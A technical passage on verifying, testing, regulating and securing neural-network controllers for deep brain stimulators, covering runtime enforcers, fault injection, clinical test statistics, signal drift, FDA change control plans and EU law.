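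The model checker also found that the switch might never happen. The pacemaker briefly ignores the upper chamber after each beat of the lower one. If an upper-chamber beat falls in that time, two fast intervals look like one slow interval, and the count of fast beats may never reach the number needed to switch.

A stimulator's fallback mode could introduce a similar fault. Suppose the clinician lowers the example patient's upper limit from 3.5 to 2.8 mA but leaves the fallback setting at 3.0 mA. If fallback mode bypasses the limiter, the current will exceed the new limit the next time the signal is lost. Engineers who tested range changes and lost signals separately would miss this fault, but a model checker would try a range change followed by a lost signal.

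Jiang and colleagues checked only one set of timing values because checking every combination was not feasible. They also had to make their simulated heart more realistic to reproduce one known fault, in which a paced beat travels backwards through the heart and triggers the next pulse. A proof about how the body and device interact is therefore only as reliable as its model of the body. The proof of an amplitude limit needs no model of the brain because it covers any value the policy could request.

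### Testing every case and building the real device

A simple limiter may not need a model checker, because every case can be tested directly. If the device sets the amplitude from 0 to 25.5 mA in steps of 0.1 mA, there are 256 possible requests, 256 possible present amplitudes, and 32,896 possible pairs of lower and upper limits. That makes about 2.2 billion cases. A computer that checked a million a second would finish in 36 minutes.

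Rules that involve time make the test longer. The 60-second rule for currents above 3.3 mA needs a timer with about 30 steps, which lengthens the test to 18 hours. If the pulse width and frequency can also vary, testing every case soon becomes impractical and a mathematical proof is the better choice.

A proof about a model protects the patient only if the device's code behaves like the model. *From Verification to Implementation*, by Pajic, Jiang and colleagues, describes a tool that translates a verified pacemaker model into a format from which other software generates the code. Simulation and hardware tests follow. Automatic translation avoids the errors a programmer might make when rewriting the model by hand, but the translation tools may contain errors of their own.

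### Enforcing a rule while the device runs

In runtime enforcement, an enforcer monitors the main controller's signals and changes any that would break a stated rule, so the controller doesn't have to be correct. The limiter is a simple enforcer, and research on pacemakers shows how to build more capable ones.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, placed an enforcer between a pacemaker and a simulated heart. One of its rules requires the lower chamber to beat within a set time after each beat of the upper chamber. If the lower chamber doesn't beat in time and the pacemaker fails to deliver a pulse, the enforcer adds the pulse. It can correct signals in both directions, and must do so within the same one-millisecond cycle because a pacemaker cannot pause while the enforcer computes a correction.

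Before building an enforcer, the method checks that from every permitted state there is at least one way to continue that satisfies all the rules. This check would expose the conflict described earlier between a newly lowered upper limit and the limit on the speed of change. The designers would have to write an exception into the speed rule before building the device.

Each enforcer took 24 to 32 lines of code and added 0.67 to 1.42% to the running time. Those percentages are misleadingly low, because most of the running time went on simulating a detailed heart, which an implant doesn't do. With a simpler simulated heart, the increase was about 7 to 10%. The added time in the detailed test works out to less than a microsecond per cycle on an 800-megahertz processor. An implant's processor may be far slower, but a policy that decides every two seconds leaves plenty of time for the enforcer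 to run.

Enforcing rules together can take more code and running time than enforcing them separately. An enforcer for two of the pacemaker rules needed 96 lines of code, compared with 32 for each rule alone, and added about twice as much running time as the two separate enforcers combined. This is a good reason to keep the list of hard limits short.

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the approach, treats the controller as a black box. This suits a neural network, because the enforcer needs only its inputs and outputs. But the pacemaker work deals with on/off signals, such as whether there is a pulse, while a stimulator's amplitude is a number. *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) develops enforcers for rules about quantities that change over time, which would suit the 60-second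 rule better.

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) puts the enforcer in separate hardware instead of software. The paper describes custom pacemaker hardware built for individual patients and checked with a model checker, and reports that it needs little extra time or power. The hardware is meant to block attacks, but it would also keep working if a fault corrupted the policy's software. A brain stimulator's limits change at programming visits, so its enforcer would need a secure way to receive new ones.

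### Putting bounds on a small network

Engineers can also prove some facts about the policy itself, and this is much easier if the network is small. The Duke group's distilled network passes ten beta readings to 20 nodes, then to ten nodes, then to one output. Not counting a constant added at each node, it has 10 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 410 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The original network has 10 × 400 + 400 × 300 + 300 × 1 = 124,300 weights.

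The simplest method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of outputs that could result. Suppose a node multiplies one reading by 0.5 and another by −0.3, then adds 0.1. If the first reading lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, the calculation is

lowest: 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 0.17

highest: 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.43

Repeating this through every layer gives a guaranteed range for the policy's output. The range is often much too wide, because the method treats the nodes in a layer as independent even though they respond to the same readings.

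More exact methods divide the problem into cases. In many networks, each hidden node is either off or passes on its sum unchanged. A network with 30 such nodes has at most 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and the calculation within each is simple enough to solve exactly. The original network's 700 nodes have up to 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 211 digits. Verification software can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, so checking larger networks may still be possible, but the small one is much easier to check.

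The limiter already guarantees the amplitude range, so bounds on the network are more useful for checking its behaviour inside that range. A developer might require at least 90% of the usual amplitude whenever all ten beta readings are well above the threshold. This would catch a policy that had learned to switch treatment off when beta stayed high, the failure that the Duke reward seems to favour. The developer could also require that a change in the readings no larger than ordinary noise never changes the amplitude by more than 0.1 mA.

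Gao and colleagues report no such bounds for their networks. A proof for the small network would not apply to the original, and rounding the weights to fit an implant's chip would require a new proof. No bound can establish that the patient should receive 90% of the usual amplitude, which could be too much if interference caused the high readings.

### Simulated patients

Tests on a computer model of the basal ganglia can reveal only so much because the model has few neurons and omits side effects, as described earlier. The tests are also less reliable when developers trained the policy in the same model, because the policy may have learned to exploit an error in the simulation and would then score well on the test by doing so.

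The FDA's 2023 guidance says that the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and will often be more detailed. It also recommends comparing a model's predictions with data that were not used to build it. For a model of the basal ganglia, a fair test would be to predict how beta power responds to stimulation between 2.0 and 3.5 mA in new patients. A model that passed would be valid only for beta power, so its developers would need separate evidence before using it to predict tremor or falls.

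Simulation is most useful for covering many situations with little effort. A thousand virtual patients, each with a different response to current and a different medication schedule, would generate about 1.3 billion decisions in a simulated month. Developers could add device faults or search for the conditions in which a policy performs worst. Each failure would be a reason to change the design. However, developers could not use the proportion of virtual patients who did badly to estimate the proportion of real patients who would.

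Control engineers also use the stability margin, which measures how much extra delay or amplification a system can take before it starts to oscillate. Under the guidance, manufacturers may use such calculations but should justify them. The standard calculations assume a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Neither the brain nor a neural network behaves that way, so developers of a learned policy would have to look for oscillations in simulation and on the bench.

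### Hardware tests and deliberate faults

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device runs in real time while a computer simulates the patient. A brain stimulator, for example, could send its pulses through a circuit that imitates the resistance of tissue. The computer would measure the current, calculate the brain's response and feed an artificial signal of a few microvolts back to the recording contacts. This can reveal faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as an overloaded amplifier or a slow radio link.

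The test equipment can distort the result. The FDA recommends measuring the equipment's accuracy and delays and accounting for them in the analysis. An extra 50 milliseconds of delay would hardly affect a policy that acts every two seconds, but it could ruin a test of a spinal cord stimulator that adjusts after each pulse.

Timing tests should measure the slowest decisions as well as the average. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 4.8 milliseconds for their full network over 200 runs, with a standard deviation of 32 milliseconds. One run of nearly half a second among 199 ordinary ones could explain that spread. Such a run would still be within the two-second limit, but an implant with a slower processor might have less time to spare.

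Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and checking the response. The requirements in this table are illustrative and use the example patient's settings from earlier sections.

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the recording contact while the current is 2.0 mA | The current reaches 3.0 mA within 24 seconds of the last valid reading, in steps of at most 0.1 mA |
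| Send a request for 36 mA | The current rises by at most 0.1 mA and automatic control ends |
| Crash the tablet | Fallback mode starts after three missed decisions |
| Raise the resistance until the implant cannot deliver 3.0 mA | The implant detects the low current and freezes the policy's request |
| Change one bit of the stored upper limit | The implant detects the change and leaves automatic control |

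A proof of the limiter's code would miss the last fault. Suppose the implant stores an upper limit of 3.5 mA as 35 steps of 0.1 mA. Flipping the binary digit worth 64 turns 35 into 99, which raises the limit to 9.9 mA. The limiter would then work exactly as proved and still allow a dangerous current, because the proof assumes that the stored limit is the one the clinician approved. Comparing the stored limit with a second copy would catch this error.

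Developers should repeat each fault at different moments, such as during a ramp, and try faults in pairs. Losing the signal while the tablet restarts may expose an error that neither fault causes alone.

### Animal studies

The FDA recommends using animals only for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer, and it encourages manufacturers to propose alternatives to animal testing. The manufacturer should explain how the animal resembles a patient in the relevant ways, set the pass criteria in advance, and account for any difference between the tested device and the finished one. Safety studies must follow federal rules on good laboratory practice.

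In testing a learned controller, animals may be most useful for showing how months of constantly changing current affect tissue, which simulation cannot determine. They can also show whether the recording contacts still work in a moving body. But animals cannot report tingling, and their movements are only a rough guide to a patient's walking or speech. Their smaller brains also change how far the current spreads, so a safe amplitude for a person cannot be taken directly from tests in rats.

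### What hours in the clinic can prove

Patients have to try the policy eventually, and supervised sessions are the safest way to start. The Duke group needed ethics board approval and FDA permission to use an investigational device. It usually kept sessions without stimulation to five minutes to limit discomfort.

The full-sized policies ran for 411 minutes and the distilled ones for 492, a total of 903 minutes. At one decision every two seconds, that is about 27,000 decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that none of them was harmful. If p is the true chance of harm per decision and n is the number of decisions, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

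(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A trial of 27,090 decisions with no harmful ones would still be compatible with a true rate of about one harmful decision in 9,000. For a controller that makes 43,200 decisions a day, that rate would mean nearly five harmful decisions a day.

Assuming a perfect record is generous, because Gao and colleagues did not count harmful decisions and they describe severe tremor returning in two participants at low amplitudes. A single harmful decision in the total would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 5,700, or between seven and eight a day.

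The calculation also wrongly treats each decision as independent. Consecutive decisions use almost the same readings, and a patient who reacts badly at 10:00 will probably still be reacting badly two seconds later. The table shows the same calculation with larger units, with every session assumed for simplicity to have lasted 15 minutes.

| What counts as one independent test | Number without harm | 95% upper bound |
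|---|---|---|
| A decision | 27,090 | 1 in 9,000 decisions |
| A 15-minute session | 60 | 5% of sessions |
| A patient | 4 | 53% of patients |

If harm depends mainly on the patient, for example because some people's beta power doesn't follow their symptoms, the last row is the most relevant. A policy that harms none of four patients in testing could still harm half of all patients.

The policies changed between visits, so the 903 minutes cover many different networks and overstate how much any one of them was tested. A policy tested in a single 20-minute session makes only 600 decisions. If none of them causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions is still 1 in 200, or about 216 a day.

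A better trial would count harmful episodes, such as five minutes of disabling tremor, because a single two-second decision rarely causes harm by itself. To show with 95% confidence that serious episodes happen less than once per patient per year, researchers would need about three patient-years of treatment without one. Treating 37 patients for 30 days would provide this, if the patients were typical and the policy stayed the same. ADAPT-PD's month-long evaluation was about that size.

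The hours of testing also need to cover the right conditions. Short clinic sessions may end before slowness returns, and they include no nights at home. A sensible next step would be a supervised stay of at least 24 hours, covering sleep and several doses of medication, before the patient uses the policy at home.

### The FDA's guidance and the technical standards

The FDA's guidance recommends testing the sensor, the control algorithm and the part that delivers treatment separately, then together. Manufacturers should also test every safety feature, including alarms and fallback modes. The finished device should meet its specifications in ordinary use and in foreseeable worst cases, such as a noisy sensor or a change in the patient's other treatments. The guidance suggests checking performance across all combinations of adjustable settings, which is feasible for a limiter but much harder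 for a device connected to a patient.

The guidance advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency, but makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. It also advises them to describe the network, how they trained it, how they divided the data between training and testing, and whether the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. The Duke group's data would be weak evidence on the last point, because the group trained each patient's policy only on data from that patient's clinic visits.

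The guidance also says that implants may need additional considerations, such as long-term use, which it does not cover. It makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies either. A company developing a brain stimulator with a learned controller could therefore follow the whole document and still not know how many patients or months of treatment the FDA would expect.

Three technical standards fill in other parts of the process:

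- **IEC 60601-1-10** covers the development of devices that measure the body and adjust treatment automatically. It asks manufacturers to specify how the controlled measurement should respond, analyse what could disturb it, define a fallback mode and log the system's variables.
- **ISO 14971** asks for the risk-management process described earlier, from identifying hazards to checking that the controls work.
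- **ISO 14708-3** applies specifically to implanted nerve and brain stimulators. It sets safety requirements for the hardware, including protection against electrical harm, excessive heat and electromagnetic interference.

Some of the measures in IEC 60601-1-10 suit a learned policy poorly, including how quickly a measurement settles at its target and how far it overshoots. The Duke policy, for example, has a threshold that beta should stay below rather than a target. The FDA accepts equivalent measures, so a developer could report how long beta takes to fall below the threshold and how often it rises back above it.

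If safety depends on the user noticing a problem and stepping in, the FDA wants test results showing that users can do so. A realistic test for the example patient would be switching to continuous stimulation with the handset during a tremor. The agency also suggests letting trainees practise with automation failures, so that they don't first meet one in real use.

The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the conditions in which the manufacturer validated the device, including how long people used it in clinical studies. An accurate label for the Duke controller would describe testing in four patients during supervised clinic sessions of no more than 20 minutes.

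## Keeping the limits valid over years

A test result reflects the patient, the lead and the policy on the day of the test, and all three can change over the years an implant stays in the body. No published study has followed a learned policy for that long, so the evidence on drift comes from patients on continuous or rule-based adaptive stimulation.

### Drift in the brain signal

Beta power changes most in the first months after surgery. Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, recorded 33 patients at up to four visits, the last as late as 44 months after surgery. In 25 hemispheres with a beta peak at all of the first three visits, power just after surgery averaged 13% of its level at three months. At 12 months it averaged 86% of that level, which was not a significant change. The low power just after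 surgery is probably due to the stun effect, in which inserting the lead temporarily weakens both the signal and the symptoms.

A policy trained in the first weeks would later receive readings several times larger than those in its training data. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* suggests waiting about four weeks before starting adaptive stimulation, or longer if beta has not settled. Behnke and colleagues put the settling period at up to three months, but they made no recordings between the first days and the third month. For a learned policy, it would be safer to wait until two recordings a few weeks apart agree.

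The frequency of the beta peak can also move. An implant typically tracks a band 5 hertz wide, so a shift of more than 5 hertz takes the peak out of the band. The policy would then receive low readings and might reduce the current, even though the patient's beta activity had not weakened. In the Berlin recordings, the largest peak moved that far or disappeared in 57% of hemispheres in the first three months, and in roughly 30% during each later period. Between 12 months and the last visit, 58% of peaks below 21 hertz moved that far or disappeared, compared with 12% of those above, so the higher-frequency peak may be the better choice for a patient with peaks in both ranges.

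Each of these recordings lasted only about 20 seconds, so some of the shifts may reflect ordinary variation. Caffi and colleagues followed one patient for 11 months, with a spectrum saved every ten minutes, and the peak stayed near 12.7 hertz. *Lack of progression of beta dynamics after long‐term subthalamic neurostimulation* reports stable beta power for up to five years. This stability helps long-term sensing, but a stable signal may also give no warning when walking or speech gets worse.

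Beta power also drifts over days. In the four patients studied in *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease*, the daily distribution of beta moved away from the programmed thresholds after every recalibration, which left the device at its minimum or maximum for long periods. The researchers trained a neural network for each patient to forecast the distribution up to six days ahead. Its forecasts of the 10th and 90th percentiles had an average error below 10%.

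One proposal is to adjust the thresholds daily, using a neural network's forecasts of the signal together with a neurologist's assessment. The assessment is essential because the network predicts the signal, not the symptoms. If software moved the thresholds based on the signal alone, it could treat a patient's decline as normal.

### Changes in the tissue, the lead and the disease

Electrode impedance falls slowly. Satzer, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Brain Stimulation Impedance Decreases Over Time*, studied 79 electrodes during periods of at least six months with no change in settings. Impedance fell by 27 ohms a year, and because the devices held the voltage constant, the current rose by 0.142 mA a year. If impedance fell at that rate from 1,000 ohms, a 3-volt setting would deliver about 3.5 mA after five years, the example patient's upper limit. Impedance may fall faster in other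 patients, since people whose settings stay the same for so long tend to be doing well. An earlier study that allowed settings to change found a fall of 80 ohms a year.

A current-controlled device corrects for this drift, so a slow fall in impedance does not require a new titration. A sudden change may mean a damaged wire. *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that impedance in 191 people with NeuroPace's implant changed soon after surgery and then stayed stable over a median of 802 days.

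Lead migration is more serious. *Postoperative lead migration in deep brain stimulation surgery* (Morishita, Hilliard and colleagues, 2017) defines it as unintended movement of the lead after surgery. On a common type of lead, the centres of neighbouring contacts are 2 millimetres apart. If the lead slips by that much, each contact sits where its neighbour was. The approved currents then apply to different tissue, and the policy's input signal comes from a different place. The patient needs a scan, a new titration and a new policy.

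Behnke and colleagues list stimulation settings for each patient. Of the 22 patients with settings for both month 3 and month 12, 12 had a change of more than 0.5 mA on at least one side, and 11 had a different frequency or pulse width. Of the 17 with settings for month 12 and a later visit, only five had a change of more than 0.5 mA. Much of the early change probably happened because clinicians were still searching for the best settings. But one patient's current on the right side rose from 1.6 to 2.6 and then 2.8 mA over two years, with the same contact, pulse width and frequency throughout, so an upper limit of 2.0 mA set at month 3 would have been too low within a year.

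A change in medication can alter both the signal and the tolerable stimulation dose. After about nine months of adaptive stimulation, the patient described by Caffi and colleagues stopped all his dopamine-related drugs. His median waking beta level hardly changed, but the typical daily spread of readings fell from 612 to 354 nanovolts. His involuntary movements also disappeared. His clinicians had set his upper limit while he was on medication, so a new titration might have allowed a higher one. A policy learned from his earlier signal would also have needed re-evaluation, because that signal varied much more.

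The table gives a reasonable response to each change. None of these studies compared different responses.

| Change | New titration? | Retrained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fall in impedance, current-controlled device | No | No |
| Slow fall in impedance, voltage-controlled device | Yes, if the current nears an approved limit | Only if doses remain wrong afterwards |
| Lead migration | Yes | Yes |
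| Worsening disease | Yes | If the policy keeps choosing doses that no longer work |
| Lasting change in medication | Yes, with and without the new drug's effect | Usually |
| Beta drift with unchanged symptoms | No | Yes, or recalibrate its input |

### Who may approve a change

Replacing the policy without changing the dose limits can still change every dose the patient receives. On a marketed device, the policy is part of the product, so the manufacturer needs the regulator's authorisation to replace it. The clinician then decides whether each patient should have the new policy. The new policy needs its own evaluation and a supervised trial, but the limiter does not need retesting if its code is unchanged.

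The treating clinician can widen the range for one patient within the approved labelling, as with any reprogramming. This requires titrating at the new end of the range and checking the fallback setting. It also requires a supervised test of the policy in the added part of the range, because the policy's training data contain few or no doses from there.

To use a range outside the labelling, the manufacturer has to submit new evidence to the regulator, or researchers have to run an approved study. US doctors may use an approved device outside its labelling on their own judgement, but that freedom is better suited to a fixed setting the doctor has just tested than to a controller that will choose among untested settings at home.

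Every release should have a version number that covers the policy, the limiter's software, the recording band and the fallback setting. The log should link each decision to that version and to the people who approved it. The current mode matters as well. In a patient described by Caffi and colleagues, the device sometimes falsely detected a sensing failure and switched to continuous stimulation. He did not know about the switch and asked for a visit because the treatment was working less well.

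The stimulation range needs a separate record that a policy rollback cannot change. If the clinician has raised the lower limit because the old one was too low, restoring the old range along with the old policy would bring the mistake back. The old policy also needs to be tested with the current range, because if its output is scaled to the range, the same output now produces a different dose. If nobody has tested that combination, returning to continuous stimulation is safer.

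### One update from proposal to release

Two years after surgery, the example patient's neurologist has reduced his levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease. Stimulation is now at the 2.0 mA minimum for 58% of his waking day, up from 30%, and he has become slower in the afternoons. The dates and criteria here are illustrative.

| Day | Step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clinician finds no fault in the signal and proposes a new titration and a new policy | Clinician |
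| 3 | Titration gives a range of 2.4–3.5 mA and a continuous setting of 3.2 mA; the team writes down the acceptance and rollback criteria | Clinician |
| 3–24 | Policy 1 runs with the new minimum and records about 900,000 decisions | Clinician |
| 24–30 | Engineers train policy 2 on the first two weeks of data and test it on the third | Manufacturer |
| 35 | The final software passes bench tests with the new limits | Manufacturer |
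| 38–39 | The patient uses policy 2 for 24 hours under supervision | Clinician |
| 40 | Policy 2 goes live, and policy 1 stays in the implant's memory | Both |
| 47 and 70 | Follow-up visits | Clinician |

The patient stays on policy 1 in the meantime so that the new recordings cover a variety of doses. The higher minimum already gives him some relief. The clinician leaves the upper limit unchanged, although the patient might tolerate more stimulation on less levodopa. That way, there is one fewer possible cause if he gets worse.

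The acceptance criteria might require that policy 2 request at least 3.0 mA in 90% of the periods the patient marked as slow, and that the limiter correct fewer than 1% of requests. If policy 2 fails on day 30, the team can collect more data or leave policy 1 in place, but it cannot relax the criteria to make policy 2 pass.

After release, the device would switch to 3.2 mA if the patient fell or had worse symptoms for two days in a row, and it would stay there until a clinician had examined him. The clinic could then restore policy 1 with the 2.4 mA minimum, a combination he has already used for more than a month.

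### The FDA's change control plans

A marketed device could follow this timetable only with advance permission. Without it, the manufacturer would normally need a supplement, an application to change an approved device. Even updates to Medtronic's programming app go through this process. The FDA approved version 5.0 for the company's dystonia system 70 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). An earlier version of the app took 89 days (*P960009 S424*, 2022). Repeating this process for every patient's new policy would be unworkable.

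Congress created an alternative in 2022. A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device, and the FDA reviews it as part of the application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, covers devices with artificial intelligence, including those that go through premarket approval, the route for most high-risk devices. The guidance is not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain the three parts of a plan, which for the example controller might look like this:

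- **Description of modifications:** the manufacturer may retrain a patient's policy on that patient's recordings, at most once a month. The inputs stay the same, and the policy still controls only amplitude.
- **Modification protocol:** the plan sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the policy, test it on data kept apart from training, install it, inform users, monitor the results and reverse the update if necessary.
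- **Impact assessment:** the manufacturer analyses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The combined effect of small policy updates is easy to overlook. Suppose the protocol accepts a new policy if it lowers the average current by no more than 3% from the previous policy's level. Twelve monthly updates could each pass and together lower the current by 31%. The plan should therefore also compare every new policy with the original.

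A change needs no new submission if it is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly. A change that is missing from the plan or fails the plan's criteria usually needs a new submission. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk describe an example from the guidance in which a manufacturer may retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. By analogy, a policy that began to control frequency as well as amplitude would probably need a new submission.

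Most changes to an authorised predetermined change control plan need a new marketing submission. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, which covers the December 2024 version, notes that the FDA wants a summary of the revisions and a copy of the plan with tracked changes. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally.

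### Whether learning in one patient could fit

The guidance does not rule out learning in a single patient. Brown and Szewczyk report that a plan may include automatic updates and patient-specific updates if the manufacturer says so. The requirement that each change be specific and testable is harder to meet.

Monthly retraining could meet this requirement, because each policy stays fixed long enough to be tested. A policy that adjusted its weights after every decision would produce 43,200 versions a day, too many to test each one before use. A design with few adjustable parameters, like the two-loop controller of Grado and colleagues, might also meet the requirement if the developers had tested the whole permitted range of those parameters in advance.

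A plan that uses patient-specific testing would also have to address gaps in the recordings, since a week of one person's data may contain no infection, bad night or missed dose. The manufacturer could add simulated disturbances and recordings from other patients, although neither would show exactly how this patient would respond.

No neurostimulator appears to have an authorised plan for changing how it controls treatment. The FDA approved a plan for one family of spinal cord stimulators in June 2024, but it covers the app patients use to control the device on Apple phones (*P010032 S213*, 2024). The approval shows that the FDA will accept a plan for an implanted stimulator, but it is little evidence of whether the agency would accept one for a learned policy. Saluda's Evoke, which adjusts spinal cord stimulation automatically, has no authorised plan in its FDA record (FDA, 2022). Evoke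 was approved ten months before Congress created these plans, so the lack of one is not evidence that the agency would refuse it.

### Research devices

Most learned policies will reach patients first through an investigational device exemption, which allows a study to use a device that the FDA has not approved for sale. Such a study needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board, as the Duke trial did. A study of a new controller needs these approvals even if the implant itself is approved. Scafa and colleagues, for example, used a stimulator certified for sale in Europe but ran it with an investigational programming app that unlocked research-only functions.

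US rules generally require a study's sponsor to get FDA approval before changing the device or the protocol. The sponsor may make some smaller design changes in response to the study's findings without prior approval, but must notify the agency within five working days. Doctors may depart from the protocol in an emergency to protect a patient. A study that retrains policies every month would do best to describe the retraining cycle, the range and the acceptance criteria in its original application, so that each new policy is a planned step.

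### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts implanted stimulators in its highest risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, must assess a stimulator before a company can sell it and approve any significant changes later. A manufacturer that replaces the controller's policy may well be changing the product, but a clinician can adjust one patient's range within the instructions for use without doing so.

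The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that forms part of a medical device requiring outside assessment. The manufacturer will have to manage the quality of its training data, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and protect the system against errors and attacks. A learned policy fits the act's definition of AI, but a simple threshold rule written entirely by engineers probably does not.

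These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) also lists an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for separate high-risk uses such as hiring software. The delay does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies in full. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving more of the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, so the division between AI law and device law could change again.

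The AI Act also permits some changes in advance. If the manufacturer described a change in the original assessment, making it later is not a substantial modification and requires no new assessment under the act. A company could therefore base its American and European plans on the same retraining protocol, but approval in one place would not carry over to the other.

### Protecting the limits from tampering

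An attacker who rewrote the stored limits could raise the dose without disabling the limiter. The second copy that guards against memory errors would not help if the attacker changed both.

Unauthorized reprogramming of an implant is a realistic risk. In August 2017 the FDA warned that someone nearby with commercially available equipment could reprogram certain Abbott pacemakers, and it approved new software for about 465,000 of them in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. A brain stimulator would need a similar backup mode that delivers continuous stimulation while the new software loads.

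Installing a new policy should require a different permission from changing the stimulation limits. The implant would accept a new policy only with the manufacturer's digital signature, and new limits only from a clinician's authenticated programmer held close to the patient. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could then install a bad policy, but the patient's dose would stay between 2.4 and 3.5 mA. A fixed ceiling that no radio command could raise would add protection against a stolen programmer.

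An attacker could use rollback to reinstall an old version with a known weakness, so the implant should keep a list of versions it will accept, and the manufacturer should remove unsafe ones from the list. Emergency staff also need a way to stop stimulation without a password. That control can be open to anyone near the patient only if it cannot raise the dose, and the patient should be able to reverse the stop.

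### When support ends

A company can close while its implants are still in use. Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019, and the more than 700 people who had received the implant lost access to the company's technical support (Drew, 2022, *Abandoned*).

A learned policy depends on its maker even more than a fixed setting does. Without the maker, there may be nobody who can retrain the policy, repair a security flaw or explain an unusual request. The patient's app may also stop working after a phone update, the kind of change the spinal cord stimulator's plan covers. A frozen policy could keep running for a while, but the clinic would eventually have to turn it off as the patient changed.

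The patient is much better off if the implant can deliver continuous stimulation without the company's servers and if a clinic can still program it. Replaceable parts also help. Caffi and colleagues describe a patient who already had Medtronic leads when his battery ran out, and surgeons connected those leads to Newronika's experimental generator. A patient whose research device loses support might be able to keep the same leads and switch to a commercial generator, though this would require another operation.

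A patient can end up in the same position when a study ends, even if the policy has worked well. Before surgery, the researchers should agree in writing who will pay for follow-up visits, battery replacements and removal of the device, and whether the patient may keep using the policy. They should also test the continuous setting again before the last study visit, while the team familiar with the device is still available.
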